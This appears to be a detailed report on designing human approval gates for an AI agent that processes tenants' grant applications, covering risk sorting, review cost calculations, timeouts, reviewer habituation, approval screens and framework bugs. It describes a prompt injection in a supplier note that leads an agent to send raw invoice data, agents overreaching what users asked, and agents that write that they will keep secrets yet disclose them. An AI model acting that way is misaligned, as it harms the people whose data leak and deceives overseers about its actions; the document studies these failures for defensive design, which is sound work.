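An action is reversible only if staff can undo its effects as well as the entry in the computer. The effect on the person matters too, since a late reminder may delay a tenant by a few days, while a wrong refusal may make her lose her home. Health and bank details need more protection than a postcode. Closing one old case may be trivial, but closing every case older than thirty days affects hundreds of people. Mistakes are also more likely when something is new, such as a rule that changed yesterday.

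Software practitioners use some of the same criteria when their agents ask for permission. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 of them and surveyed 115, and found that their decisions depended on an action's scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, where the agent was running, and how familiar they were with it. Familiarity is the least reliable of these, because a clerk can get used to an agent without checking its work.

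| Action | Main consideration | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Write the questions and privacy notice, and publish the form | Affects every applicant | Design approval |
| Connect the case system, email and payments, and set who can open stored data | Affects every applicant, and nobody can undo a leak | Design approval |
| Change a question, rule, connection or model | New, and affects all later applicants | New design approval |
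| Read a submission and create a case record | Reversible while the data stay inside the charity | None |
| Update an existing record | A wrong match can expose one tenant's data to another | None if name, address and email all match; otherwise case approval |
| Send a standard acknowledgement or reminder | Small effect, fixed wording | None |
| Send an email written by the model | May disclose data or make a false promise | Case approval |
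| Pay a grant | Hard to recover, but delay can harm the tenant | None if code confirms the cap, the account and that no earlier payment exists; otherwise case approval |
| Refuse a grant | Severe effect, and the tenant may not appeal | Case approval with the full file |
| Contact a landlord or give a name to a partner | Irreversible, and the tenant may have withdrawn consent | Case approval, with a new check of consent |
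| Close, delete or email many cases at once | Number of people | A person approves the full list |
| Let the model search other tenants' records or look up an applicant online | Unnecessary for the decision | Blocked in code |

The table doesn't cover everything an agent might try. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a useful default in which rules block dangerous actions and allow low-risk ones, and anything else goes to a person. If the grant agent found an unplanned way to send text messages, the workflow would pause for a person's approval.

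*An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a three-tier scheme for security teams in finance. In Tier 1, the agent does reversible work alone, such as summarising or looking things up. Tier 2 requires an analyst's countersignature for medium-impact actions, reversible steps to contain a threat, and actions that depend on how confident the agent is. Tier 3 requires a named person's explicit approval, with recorded reasons, for actions that are severe, hard to reverse or affect customers, and for extension upgrades that request new permissions. Approving such an upgrade resembles approving a new design.

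On the grant form, reading a submission would be Tier 1 and refusing a grant would be Tier 3. But a reminder also reaches a "customer", so the scheme, interpreted strictly, could require the same approval for reminders as for refusals. The tiers don't explicitly depend on how many people an action affects or how new the action is.

A more serious problem is that the main agent chooses the tier. If it is wrongly confident about a payslip, it may also bypass the reviewer. The charity's table mostly depends on the type of action, which ordinary code can recognise.

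Reversibility also depends on who bears the effects. In the scheme's worked example, an apparent impostor asks for a transfer of €184,000, and the scheme classifies holding the payment as reversible. That is reasonable for a bank, but if a hold delays a tenant's grant until after her eviction hearing, she can't have the hearing again. Fatouros and colleagues plan to test whether the agent chooses the right tier, but they haven't done so yet.

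### When a review is worth its cost

A simple calculation can test these judgements. Let *p* be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, and *L* the loss if a wrong action goes through. Without review, the average loss per action is *pL*.

Now add a reviewer who catches a wrong action with probability *d* and blocks a correct one with probability *f*. The errors she misses cost *p*(1 − *d*)*L* on average. If *B* is the cost of blocking one correct action, her false alarms cost (1 − *p*)*fB*. The review itself costs *c*. Review is worthwhile if the total is lower with her than without her:

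*pL* > *p*(1 − *d*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*fB* + *c*

Subtracting *p*(1 − *d*)*L* from both sides gives:

*p* · *d* · *L* > (1 − *p*) · *f* · *B* + *c*

The left side is the loss she prevents, and the right side is what her mistakes and her time cost.

Suppose that 2% of 1,000 actions are wrong, and that the reviewer blocks 60% of the wrong actions and 10% of the correct ones. She blocks 12 of the 20 wrong actions and misses 8. She also blocks 98 of the 980 correct actions, so only 12 of the 110 actions she blocks are wrong. Whether her review is worthwhile depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. The amounts below are invented and apply to one action.

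| Action | L | B | c | Loss prevented | Cost of review | Worth reviewing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder email | £5 | £1 | £1 | £0.06 | £1.10 | No |
| Refusal | £1,500 | £10 | £5 | £18.00 | £5.98 | Yes |
| Payment | £600 | £100 | £5 | £7.20 | £14.80 | No |

A wrong reminder confuses a tenant for a day, and she can usually clear it up by replying. A wrong refusal costs a tenant the £600 grant and may contribute to her losing her home. Delaying a correct refusal does less harm, though it leaves the tenant less time to look for help elsewhere. With these figures, reviewing refusals is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches at least a fifth of the wrong ones.

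Payments don't need a person's approval here, even though organisations tend to guard money first. Delaying a correct payment can hurt a tenant badly, and ordinary code can check the cap, the account and earlier payments without taking ten minutes of a clerk's time. This could change if fraud made wrong payments more common or more expensive.

The rule ignores who bears each loss, although skipping a review saves the charity staff time and a wrong refusal harms the tenant. If the law gives her a right to have a person take part in the decision, that right doesn't depend on whether the review's benefits outweigh the staff time it takes.

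An average error rate can also hide a higher rate for some groups. Suppose one application in ten includes a handwritten letter, and the model gets 8% of those wrong but only 1.3% of the rest, an average of about 2%. If a wrong refusal cost £400, reviewing all refusals would fail the test, because each review would prevent an average loss of £4.80 but cost £5.98. Reviewing only the refusals of people who sent handwritten letters would pass, because each review would prevent an average loss of £19.20 and cost £5.92.

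The rule can also mislead when many errors have the same cause. A reviewer who trusts the faulty twelve-month rule has a *d* of zero for the wrong refusals it causes, whatever her average *d*. The same kind of calculation gives the value of design approval. If a new form had a 5% chance of containing such a fault, and the fault would wrongly refuse 600 people a year at £1,500 each, a manager who noticed half of these faults would prevent an average loss of £22,500, which would justify spending much more than a day reading the design.

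### Why silence must not count as approval

n8n offers a template for a workflow with an approval gate. Sarvia, in *Production AI Playbook*, designed it for reviewing written content, but it resembles the charity's workflow because it starts with a form. n8n's *Production AI Playbook*, the guide that goes with it, explains the steps.

1. Someone submits text through the form and chooses Slack or email for the review.
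2. A model rewrites the text.
3. The workflow sends the result to a reviewer with "Approve" and "Reject" buttons, and pauses.
4. It resumes when the reviewer clicks a button or the time limit runs out.
5. If the reviewer approved, the workflow publishes the text. If the reviewer rejected it, a separate path handles the rejection. If nobody answered, the workflow emails a manager.

For a grant, the model would propose a refusal in the second step, and the charity rather than the applicant would choose the review channel. The email to the manager would need its own buttons, because a notice alone doesn't let the manager make a decision. In a case study of this template, Tang and colleagues concluded that a good approval design has to handle a lack of response as well as approval and rejection.

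When the time limit runs out, the workflow continues with no approval data, so in the fourth step the builder must first check whether an answer exists. If the builder checks only for "rejected" and treats everything else as approval, the workflow will refuse every tenant whose case nobody opened.

Some builders deliberately let a workflow approve items when no reviewer responds. In *I Added a 'Human Approval Gate' to My n8n Workflows*, a recipe on a community site, Gunderson describes a workflow that warns reviewers it will approve the item automatically after a deadline. Gunderson recommends automatic rejection for risky items, but the published workflow checks only whether the time has run out, so clicking "Reject" leads to the same "Approved" message as clicking "Approve".

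A reviewer who doesn't answer may agree, but she may also be ill, have too many cases, or have missed the message because it went to spam. If silence counts as approval, the workflow gets the least checking when staff are busiest. Suppose a clerk can properly review only 250 of the month's 400 refusals. The workflow would then refuse the other 150 tenants without anyone considering their cases. The charity could also cut its review costs by leaving the post empty, and an attacker could get actions approved by flooding the queue with forms.

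*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent pause if the user doesn't respond. But for a tenant with an eviction hearing on Thursday, an endless pause has much the same effect as a refusal. The workflow should pass the case to a second named person while there is still time to decide, and keep it marked undecided until someone decides.

If a reminder email is safe to send without review, the charity can remove the approval step and record the email as automatic. Keeping the step but letting the email go out when the approval request expires would create a record of human approval that never happened.

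### How people respond to agents' requests

The best field data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Its users were approving computer commands, mostly for their own projects, so the figures may not apply to clerks deciding about tenants. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported 97%. Users rejected 39% of Claude's proposed plans, perhaps because a plan is easier to judge than a single command, or because rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for changes.

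A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests are probably harmless. To test for carelessness, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and showed each of them one clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier that judges whether actions are safe blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it was introducing the classifier to replace approval requests. The testers also had little to lose, because they weren't working on their own projects.

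People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Those who approved actions one at a time let through 40.3% of the overreaching actions they saw, so they stopped about 60%, which matches the rate in the cost example. At the lower rate of Anthropic's testers, ten-minute reviews of refusals would not be worth their cost, so the charity would have to measure its own reviewers' rate.

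Many people avoid permission requests. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an earlier Anthropic study found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that users gave the agent more autonomy as they gained experience. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking.

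Anthropic responded by replacing most approval requests with the classifier. This "auto mode" became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps. Routine actions such as reading files go ahead without a check, and the classifier judges the riskier ones. If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* claims that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

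In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

A classifier like this could stop the grant agent from closing hundreds of cases when the manager had asked only for a list. It would be much less useful for checking refusals because, as Anthropic described the design, it receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the contents of the files the agent has read. Without the tenant's payslip, it couldn't detect that £1,900 was wrong. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

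Approval rates are also a poor guide to which approval steps to remove. n8n suggests that if a reviewer approves 99% of a workflow's outputs, the step can probably run automatically with occasional checks. But Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. Even a careful reviewer who approves 99% of 400 refusals a month still stops four. If she is right about all four, she prevents £6,000 of losses, and her time costs about £2,000.

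### Fewer gates or a gate on every action

The strongest reason to approve every action on personal data is that people may sort the actions wrongly. The Maria Santos case began with a search for a record, which a manager could easily have put in the "no approval" group. In the simulated-day experiment, one group wrote four rules in advance about what the agent could do. In the initial sample, this group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved actions one at a time. Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, so the size of the gap is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 40 points). Still, the result is a reason not to trust a sorting table that nobody has tested.

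Tenants might also reasonably object to the charity deciding which uses of their data deserve attention. They didn't choose the agent, and they would suffer if the charity underestimated a risk.

Requiring approval for every action would solve this only if reviewers kept paying attention. The participants in that experiment supervised 18 actions, but 5,000 approvals a month is about 240 every working day. If a clerk's catch rate fell to 5%, as it did among Anthropic's testers after 50 requests, her review of a refusal would prevent an average loss of only £1.50 instead of £18. Approving harmless acknowledgements would then have made her worse at catching wrong refusals. Clerks reading case files may tire more slowly than programmers approving commands, but they probably won't read the 200th file of the day as carefully as the first.

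Requiring approval for more actions would also reduce tenants' privacy, because a member of staff sees the tenant's details at each approval. Staff don't need to read about someone's broken arm to approve a standard acknowledgement.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often offer only constant approval requests or a model reviewer that users can barely control. Software makers could do more to spare users this choice. The grant workflow is easier to manage than a general-purpose agent because its actions are known in advance. The charity can test its sorting table on old applications, have ordinary code enforce it, and send anything the table doesn't list to a person.

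Requiring approval for fewer actions is therefore better for the charity, provided that a manager approves the sorting table as part of the design and the charity checks a sample of the automatic actions afterwards. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 400 refusals and another 100 exceptions, such as uncertain record matches and emails written by the model, would take staff about 83 hours a month, or roughly half of one full-time job.

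## What the approver sees and whether errors are caught

Those 83 hours of review will help tenants only if the clerk can recognise a wrong refusal on her screen. Many approval prompts give reviewers little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in current products show a raw computer command on a single line. In 31 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, users had approved something they couldn't properly judge, typically because the prompt showed the command but not its effect on their files. The charity's equivalent would be a box that reads "Allow send_email?"

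### When every step looks permitted

Even a clear description of the next step may not be enough for the approver to catch a problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. A prompt injection in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name is ordinary. To see the problem, the user would have to know what the agent put in the file several steps earlier. The paper calls this a *cumulative authorization failure*, in which a step that is acceptable by itself completes a result that the user had forbidden.

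The same thing could happen with the grant form. Suppose the manager has told the agent that it may share tenants' names and phone numbers with the debt-advice partner, but that whatever tenants write in the free-text box must stay inside the charity. The agent makes the partner's list by exporting case summaries, and one of them mentions that a tenant left her husband after he broke her arm. The clerk sees "Send referrals.csv to the debt-advice partner?" and has no reason to refuse.

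This kind of failure can happen without an attacker. In the Maria Santos case, a clerk shown only the refusal email would have seen the right name and the address from the tenant's record. To stop the email, she would have needed to know that the income figure came from another woman's submission.

### Four approval screens compared

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen for these cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, based on four principles.

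1. It quotes the user's original instruction word for word, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember it.
2. It shows the exact tool, file and recipient, taken from the system's own log rather than from the agent's description.
3. It states the combined effect of the proposed step and the earlier ones. In the invoice example, it states that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that the proposed step would send it to the auditor. It doesn't label this a violation, because that is for the reviewer to judge.
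4. It links each part of that statement to the logged events that support it, and shows any gaps in the evidence.

The study compared the ledger with three other screens, using 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one screen and made 12 decisions, 960 in total. Half of the proposed actions broke the user's instructions.

| Screen | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
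|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Description with the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The same details, the original instruction and a log of events in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Legitimate approvals also fell slightly, which suggests that people became a little more reluctant to approve anything, but unsafe approvals fell much more.

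The log and the ledger contain the same facts, so comparing them shows the effect of arrangement alone. After adjustment for differences between participants and scenarios, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe actions with the ledger. However, the 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true difference, runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the arrangement may have made no difference. The researchers also hadn't preregistered their analysis, or publicly committed to it before collecting the data. The case for showing reviewers the history is therefore much stronger than the case for this particular layout.

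The ledger was no better than the log when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, the hardest version of the problem the ledger was designed for. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such actions with each screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too compressed for these cases and that a diagram of the steps might work better.

### Tracing where data came from

In the experiment, the statements on the ledger were always correct. In real use, software has to produce them, and Hossain and colleagues built a monitor to do this. A recorder logs what the agent actually does, and the monitor uses the log to keep a lineage graph, a map of which files came from which data and who has access to them. When the agent writes a new file *z*, the file inherits the ancestry *L* of everything the agent used to make it:

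*L*(*z*) ⊇ *L*(*input 1*) ∪ *L*(*input 2*) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*input k*)

The ancestry of *z* includes at least the ancestry of every input. On the grant form, referrals.csv would have the free text in its ancestry through the case summaries, even if the agent gave the file a harmless name. Ancestry is similar to the labels that information-flow control attaches to values, except that here a person can also read the labels. The rule is deliberately cautious, so the charity should expect some false alarms. For example, a list of only names would carry the same ancestry if the agent had made it from those summaries.

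Before an important action, the monitor works out the likely effect and compares it with the user's instructions. It then returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the lineage is incomplete, "unknown". In a test on 120 violations, it detected 107 (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It also raised five false alarms on 120 legitimate actions. The full version detected 86.2% of the cumulative violations, while a version without the links between files detected 60.0%.

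The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. For an agent running a small Llama model, blocking violations and unknowns reduced the share of attacks that had an unsafe effect from 43.3% to 5.0%. The agent completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, down from 104. Results were similar for a second small model.

The attacks were scripted, and the monitor had a complete log. When part of the log was missing, it detected 63.8% of cumulative violations. The charity's data pass through a form service, a case system, email and payment software, and the monitor could lose track of the data at any of them. Lineage also cannot show that the model misread an answer. If the model took a tenant's old pay from her answer instead of her current pay, the lineage would correctly show that the figure came from her submission.

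### How well people oversee agents with personal data

Reviewers can also miss a disclosure that is in plain view. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, gave each of 300 people in the United States one of six situations, such as answering a friend who wants help with a job opportunity. Participants wrote their own reply, read one by an agent, and then chose the one they preferred or said that both looked good. In the job scenario, the agent's reply revealed another candidate's traumatic experience. The researchers didn't mention privacy until participants had chosen. They then listed the sensitive facts in the agent's reply and asked how harmful it would be to share each one.

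In their own drafts, participants disclosed an average of 15.7% of the facts they later rated as harmful. In the replies they chose, the average was 38.4% if only a clear preference for the agent's reply counts as accepting it, and 55.0% if "both look good" also counts. The higher figure is probably closer to what would happen at an approval gate, where someone with no objection clicks "approve". Only 85 participants (28.3%) rejected the agent's reply and gave privacy as a reason. Most of the others judged the replies on qualities such as tone and wording.

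The researchers picked scenarios in which the agent had disclosed every sensitive fact, so these figures don't show how often agents leak. Listing the facts may also have made them look more harmful than they did in the message. Some of the replies came from models as old as GPT-3.5, but *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) found that 12 of 15 recent agents leaked information in more than half of its test scenarios.

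People often recognised the harm once the facts were set out separately. An approval screen could likewise list the personal facts that a message would disclose, and to whom. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether such a list would change decisions, but it would take little work to add.

Describing an action plainly does not ensure a careful decision either. In a simulated-day experiment from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 people approved or rejected each action based on a description in ordinary language, spending about eight seconds per action on average. Twelve of them let the agent read recent bank transactions and 12 let it read private messages, although the day's tasks required neither. People in all three of the experiment's groups reported feeling highly in control, including the group that let through the most overreach.

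Better layouts can make this overconfidence worse. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used an agent that listed all its steps. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases the agent had estimated a child's price it couldn't find, and only three participants noticed.

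The second study compared three ways of summarising an agent's work. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. The tasks differed between designs, so the summaries may not account for the whole gap, but participants' explanations help explain it. Several accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable.

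In the third study, the researchers compared the original list of steps with a new screen that linked the checklist to the underlying evidence. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took about 230 seconds on average with the new screen, compared with 271 with the original. Accuracy barely changed, rising from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48. When participants wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new screen, compared with 3.6 with the original. With so few people, the speed gain could be due to chance, and the evidence for the rise in confidence is only slightly stronger.

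In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, confidence matched accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log. One likely reason is that the ledger's statements were always true. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues based their check marks on the agent's own account, so the screen showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. A grant screen would have the same fault if a tick beside "Income checked" meant only that the model had recorded an income. Nobody has tested how often reviewers notice when the ledger is wrong, and Hossain and colleagues call this a necessary next study.

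### Habituation and automation bias

*Habituation* is the weakening of a response to something repeated, such as approval requests that are nearly always harmless. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. A clerk on her 300th refusal may stop opening payslips because of habituation. If she does open one and sees £1,150, automation bias may lead her to assume that the £1,900 recorded by the model is correct anyway.

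The best recent field evidence on habituation comes from software rather than public services. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, through 11,429 reviews in about seven months. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%. Over the same period, approval rates for code written by people in the same projects declined, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

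The reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which suggests that at least some of them were checking less. The agents may also have improved during those months, in which case approving more of their code would be reasonable. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly and don't claim to have shown the cause.

In the largest recent experiment on employment, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI system. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) first reported that they largely ignored the advice. EU Policy Lab (2025) later reported that they were just as likely to follow the advice whether or not the system had been programmed for fairness, and that the fair system reduced gender bias. It concluded that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent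 discrimination.

The reviewers failed to tell good advice from bad. Simple automation bias doesn't explain this, because they largely ignored the system rather than deferring to it. A clerk looking at one refusal would have the same difficulty, because even if a model refuses tenants from one country more often, each refusal can come with a plausible reason. Only a comparison across many cases would show the pattern, so the charity can't rely on the approval screen to reveal it.

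More accurate advice can also make experienced reviewers less careful. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes an earlier study of recruiters in which the more experienced ones benefited from a lower-quality AI system but did worse than inexperienced colleagues with a better one.

For public benefits, *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) argues that caseworkers may over-rely on a decision-support tool called Avola because they think it simply implements the law. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how often it happens. However, Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that a chatbot for questions about benefit programmes improved caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%, based on a randomised trial and a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), summarising research of this kind, adds that caseworkers benefit only if the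 chatbot's answers are accurate. The charity should therefore make sure its clerks can see the model's work and easily spot its mistakes.

### A screen for refusing one grant

The tenant who wrote that her pay had fallen from £1,900 to £1,150 a month might also have attached a payslip and a letter from her employer. If the charity's limit is £1,600 and the model proposes a refusal based on the old figure, the clerk could see the following screen.

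| Part of the screen | What it shows in this case |
|---|---|
| What will happen | The workflow will refuse the application and send the email below. Staff can reopen the case but can't recall the email. |
| The applicant's own words | Her full answer, with the payslip open beside it |
| The rule applied | "Monthly income must be below £1,600", in the trustees' wording, with their note on backdated benefits |
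| The source of each fact | Income £1,900: her answer, with the sentence about her pay highlighted. Arrears £640: her rent statement. Earlier grants: none in the case system. |
| Whose record this is | The name, address and email on the submission, next to those on the case record |
| What is missing | The model hasn't opened the employer's letter. |
| The exact message and recipient | The full email and address, and a note that it discloses her income |
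| The choices | Refuse; correct a fact and apply the rules again; ask the tenant a question; pass the case to a named colleague |

The clerk can see from the highlighted sentence that the model took the old figure, so no software has to detect the mistake. To produce the highlight, the model would have to quote the exact words it relied on, and ordinary code would check that they appear in the submission. The model could still pick a misleading sentence, so the whole answer should stay visible. The screen leaves out the tenant's bank details because the clerk doesn't need them to refuse a grant.

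The source list is useful because evidence against an error is often already in the file. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 72% of agents' failed runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

Code can fill the "missing" row by comparing the attachments the tenant sent with those the model opened. The screen should distinguish a document nobody has read from one that contradicts the application. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study asked for this kind of distinction, and one praised the checklist because it showed what the agent couldn't find.

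None of these entries should depend on the agent's assurances. *AgentTell* (2026) tested whether agents browsing the web would reveal private facts they had learned earlier. In 1,383 sessions, the agent wrote in its notes that it wouldn't share what it had learned, and in 784 of those (56.7%) it revealed the secret anyway. One agent did so by opening the help page for the user's own subscription plan. So a line written by the agent, such as "This email contains no private information", would be worse than no line at all. The charity should generate the list of disclosures from the email itself, and the workflow must send exactly the version the clerk approved.

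With only "approve" and "reject", the clerk could stop this refusal but couldn't indicate what was wrong with it. Some participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted a third option for the same reason. If the clerk changes the income to £1,150, the workflow can apply the rules again and propose a payment. The screen shouldn't preselect a choice or offer a button that refuses every case in the queue.

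The charity could also hide the model's figure and proposed decision until the clerk has entered the income from the payslip herself. If she has typed £1,150 and the model's figure is £1,900, she then has to consider the difference. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) proposes a similar order for food benefits in the United States, in which a caseworker decides first and a model then checks the case for errors. But the study simulated the reviews instead of observing caseworkers, and it warns that people may fail to correct an error even when the model flags it correctly.

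### Would clerks skip a fuller screen?

The main objection to this design is that it asks clerks to read too much. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took about twice as long with the ledger as with the short description, and rated it considerably more demanding. One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study expected to check only some of a long list of requirements, but still found the list reassuring. If clerks do the same, the charity's screen would look more impressive without improving their decisions.

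People also skip short prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes the habit of allowing everything to prompts that are excessive and uninformative, and shortening them would fix neither problem. Arrangement also affects speed. People decided about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log, which contained the same facts.

The extra time is small compared with the harm of a wrong refusal. Suppose 2% of the charity's 400 monthly refusals are wrong and its clerks perform like the volunteers. Replacing the short description with the ledger would stop two or three more wrong refusals a month and delay about 23 more correct ones. The clerks would spend less than two extra hours a month on this. Using the earlier invented costs of £1,500 for each wrong refusal and £10 for each correct one delayed, the change would prevent about £3,700 of losses a month and cause about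 £230 in delays.

This estimate is probably optimistic. Half of the volunteers' cases were violations, which gave them good reason to stay alert for 12 decisions. A clerk who sees eight wrong refusals among 400 will expect the next refusal to be correct. The objection does hold for minor approvals. To confirm an uncertain record match, the clerk needs two sets of contact details and the reason for the doubt, and the full refusal screen would only distract her.

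For refusals, the charity can measure whether clerks read the screen by adding a few invented applications with known mistakes to each clerk's queue and making sure the workflow sends nothing for them. Clerks should know about the tests but not which applications are invented. Yu and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers and having someone recheck long unbroken runs of approvals. If clerks catch most of the planted mistakes in the morning but few in the late afternoon, the charity should shorten their sessions. If they miss the same mistake all day, such as an income that doesn't match the payslip, the charity should change how the screen shows that information.

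## Making approval and rejection take effect

Suppose a clerk clicks "Reject" because the model used a tenant's old pay. Her rejection helps the tenant only if it stops the refusal email. The email is the *protected action*, the downstream action that an approval gate should control. The gate must prevent a rejected action and ensure that an approved one happens once, exactly as the clerk approved it.

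A gate has to block rejected actions and let approved ones go through, and it can do one perfectly while failing at the other. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) scored two extreme systems on 100 cases. One never acted, so it prevented every rejected action but completed no approved ones. The other always acted, so it completed every approved action but prevented no rejected ones. On the grant form, the first system would leave tenants waiting for money that the charity had agreed to pay, and the second would act whatever the clerk decided.

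Deng and colleagues count a rejected action as a failure even if the system later reverses it, which makes sense for an email that a tenant has already read. They treat approved work as a debt, as long as the action is still possible and its conditions still hold:

*work still owed* = *actions approved in the latest decision* − *actions shown to be complete*

An action leaves this list only when the system it should have changed contains evidence of the change, such as the bank's record of a payment. The agent's own report isn't enough. The list can't reveal a double payment, though, because a payment made twice also counts as complete.

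### Why a button is not enough

An approval button only collects an answer, and another part of the workflow has to act on it. According to Elastic's *waitForApproval*, a page about the search company's workflow software, clicking "Decline" completes the approval step successfully and doesn't cancel the workflow, so the builder has to add a condition that tests the answer. If the charity's builder forgot that condition, the refusal email would go out whichever button the clerk clicked.

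Some approval gates have no way to reject a request. n8n's *Message Operations* describes a Gmail approval request that has only an "Approve" button unless the builder adds another.

In CrewAI, a framework for building agents, the reviewer can type a comment, which a language model converts into an outcome such as "approved" or "rejected". If a clerk reviewing a refusal types "fine if the payslip is right", the model may or may not classify her comment as approval. CrewAI's *Human Feedback in Flows* recommends a safe default for reviewers who type nothing. But one of its examples sets the default to "approved", so pressing Enter on an empty line would publish the content.

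The button may also fail to show who made the decision. n8n's *Approvals* explains that anyone with the link in a standard Slack approval message can respond, and that n8n can't identify who did. A newer version, still in preview, can restrict approval to named people. Elastic advises against using its public approval links for actions that are hard to reverse, which would include refusing a grant.

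### An audit of models, frameworks and workflows

Deng and colleagues looked for failures at three levels: the model that chooses each step, the framework that pauses and restarts the agent, and the workflow that connects the decision to the action.

For the models, they used the simulated shop from τ-bench, where agents cancel orders and change addresses. Three models each handled 100 cases twice, once with an approval and once with a rejection. They carried out none of the 300 rejected actions and completed 293 of the 300 approvals. GPT-6.1-Sol finished 96 of its 100, Claude Haiku 5.5 finished 97, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash finished all of them. (With 100 rejections per model, a true failure rate of up to 3.7% could still have produced no failures.)

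In most of the seven incomplete cases, a model asked again for approval it already had. In one, GPT-6.1-Sol had approval for two cancellations, made one and asked about the other again. Another was more defensible, because the model asked again in order to tell the customer about a price difference it had found. In 3,300 further runs with approvals, the models left 68 unfinished, about 2%. Restating the exact approved action in the prompt raised GPT-6.1-Sol's completions from 142 to 150 out of 150 on the same tasks, but it didn't clearly help Claude Haiku 5.5, and chance could explain the differences. The charity can avoid the problem by having ordinary code carry out an approved refusal, so that it doesn't depend on a model.

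In their framework-level test, Deng and colleagues kept the proposed actions fixed, so any lost work was due to the software. CrewAI 1.15.37 recorded approvals correctly, but after a pause in some branching workflows, it didn't schedule the approved step to run. It omitted 336 of 672 approved actions and blocked all 672 rejected ones. When the researchers repaired a copy of the code, all 672 approved actions ran. On the grant form, this fault would mean that the record showed a grant as approved when nobody had paid it. The runs repeated only 42 proposals, so the 50% omission rate doesn't generalize to all CrewAI workflows.

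Google's Agent Development Kit can drop an approved action when two approvals arrive in the same reply. In three tasks, an agent proposed two cancellations at once. Both cancellations happened if the approvals arrived one at a time or as separate replies. If the approvals were combined in one reply, the framework made only one cancellation, in all three tasks and with all three models. If a clerk approved payments to two tenants together, only one tenant might therefore be paid.

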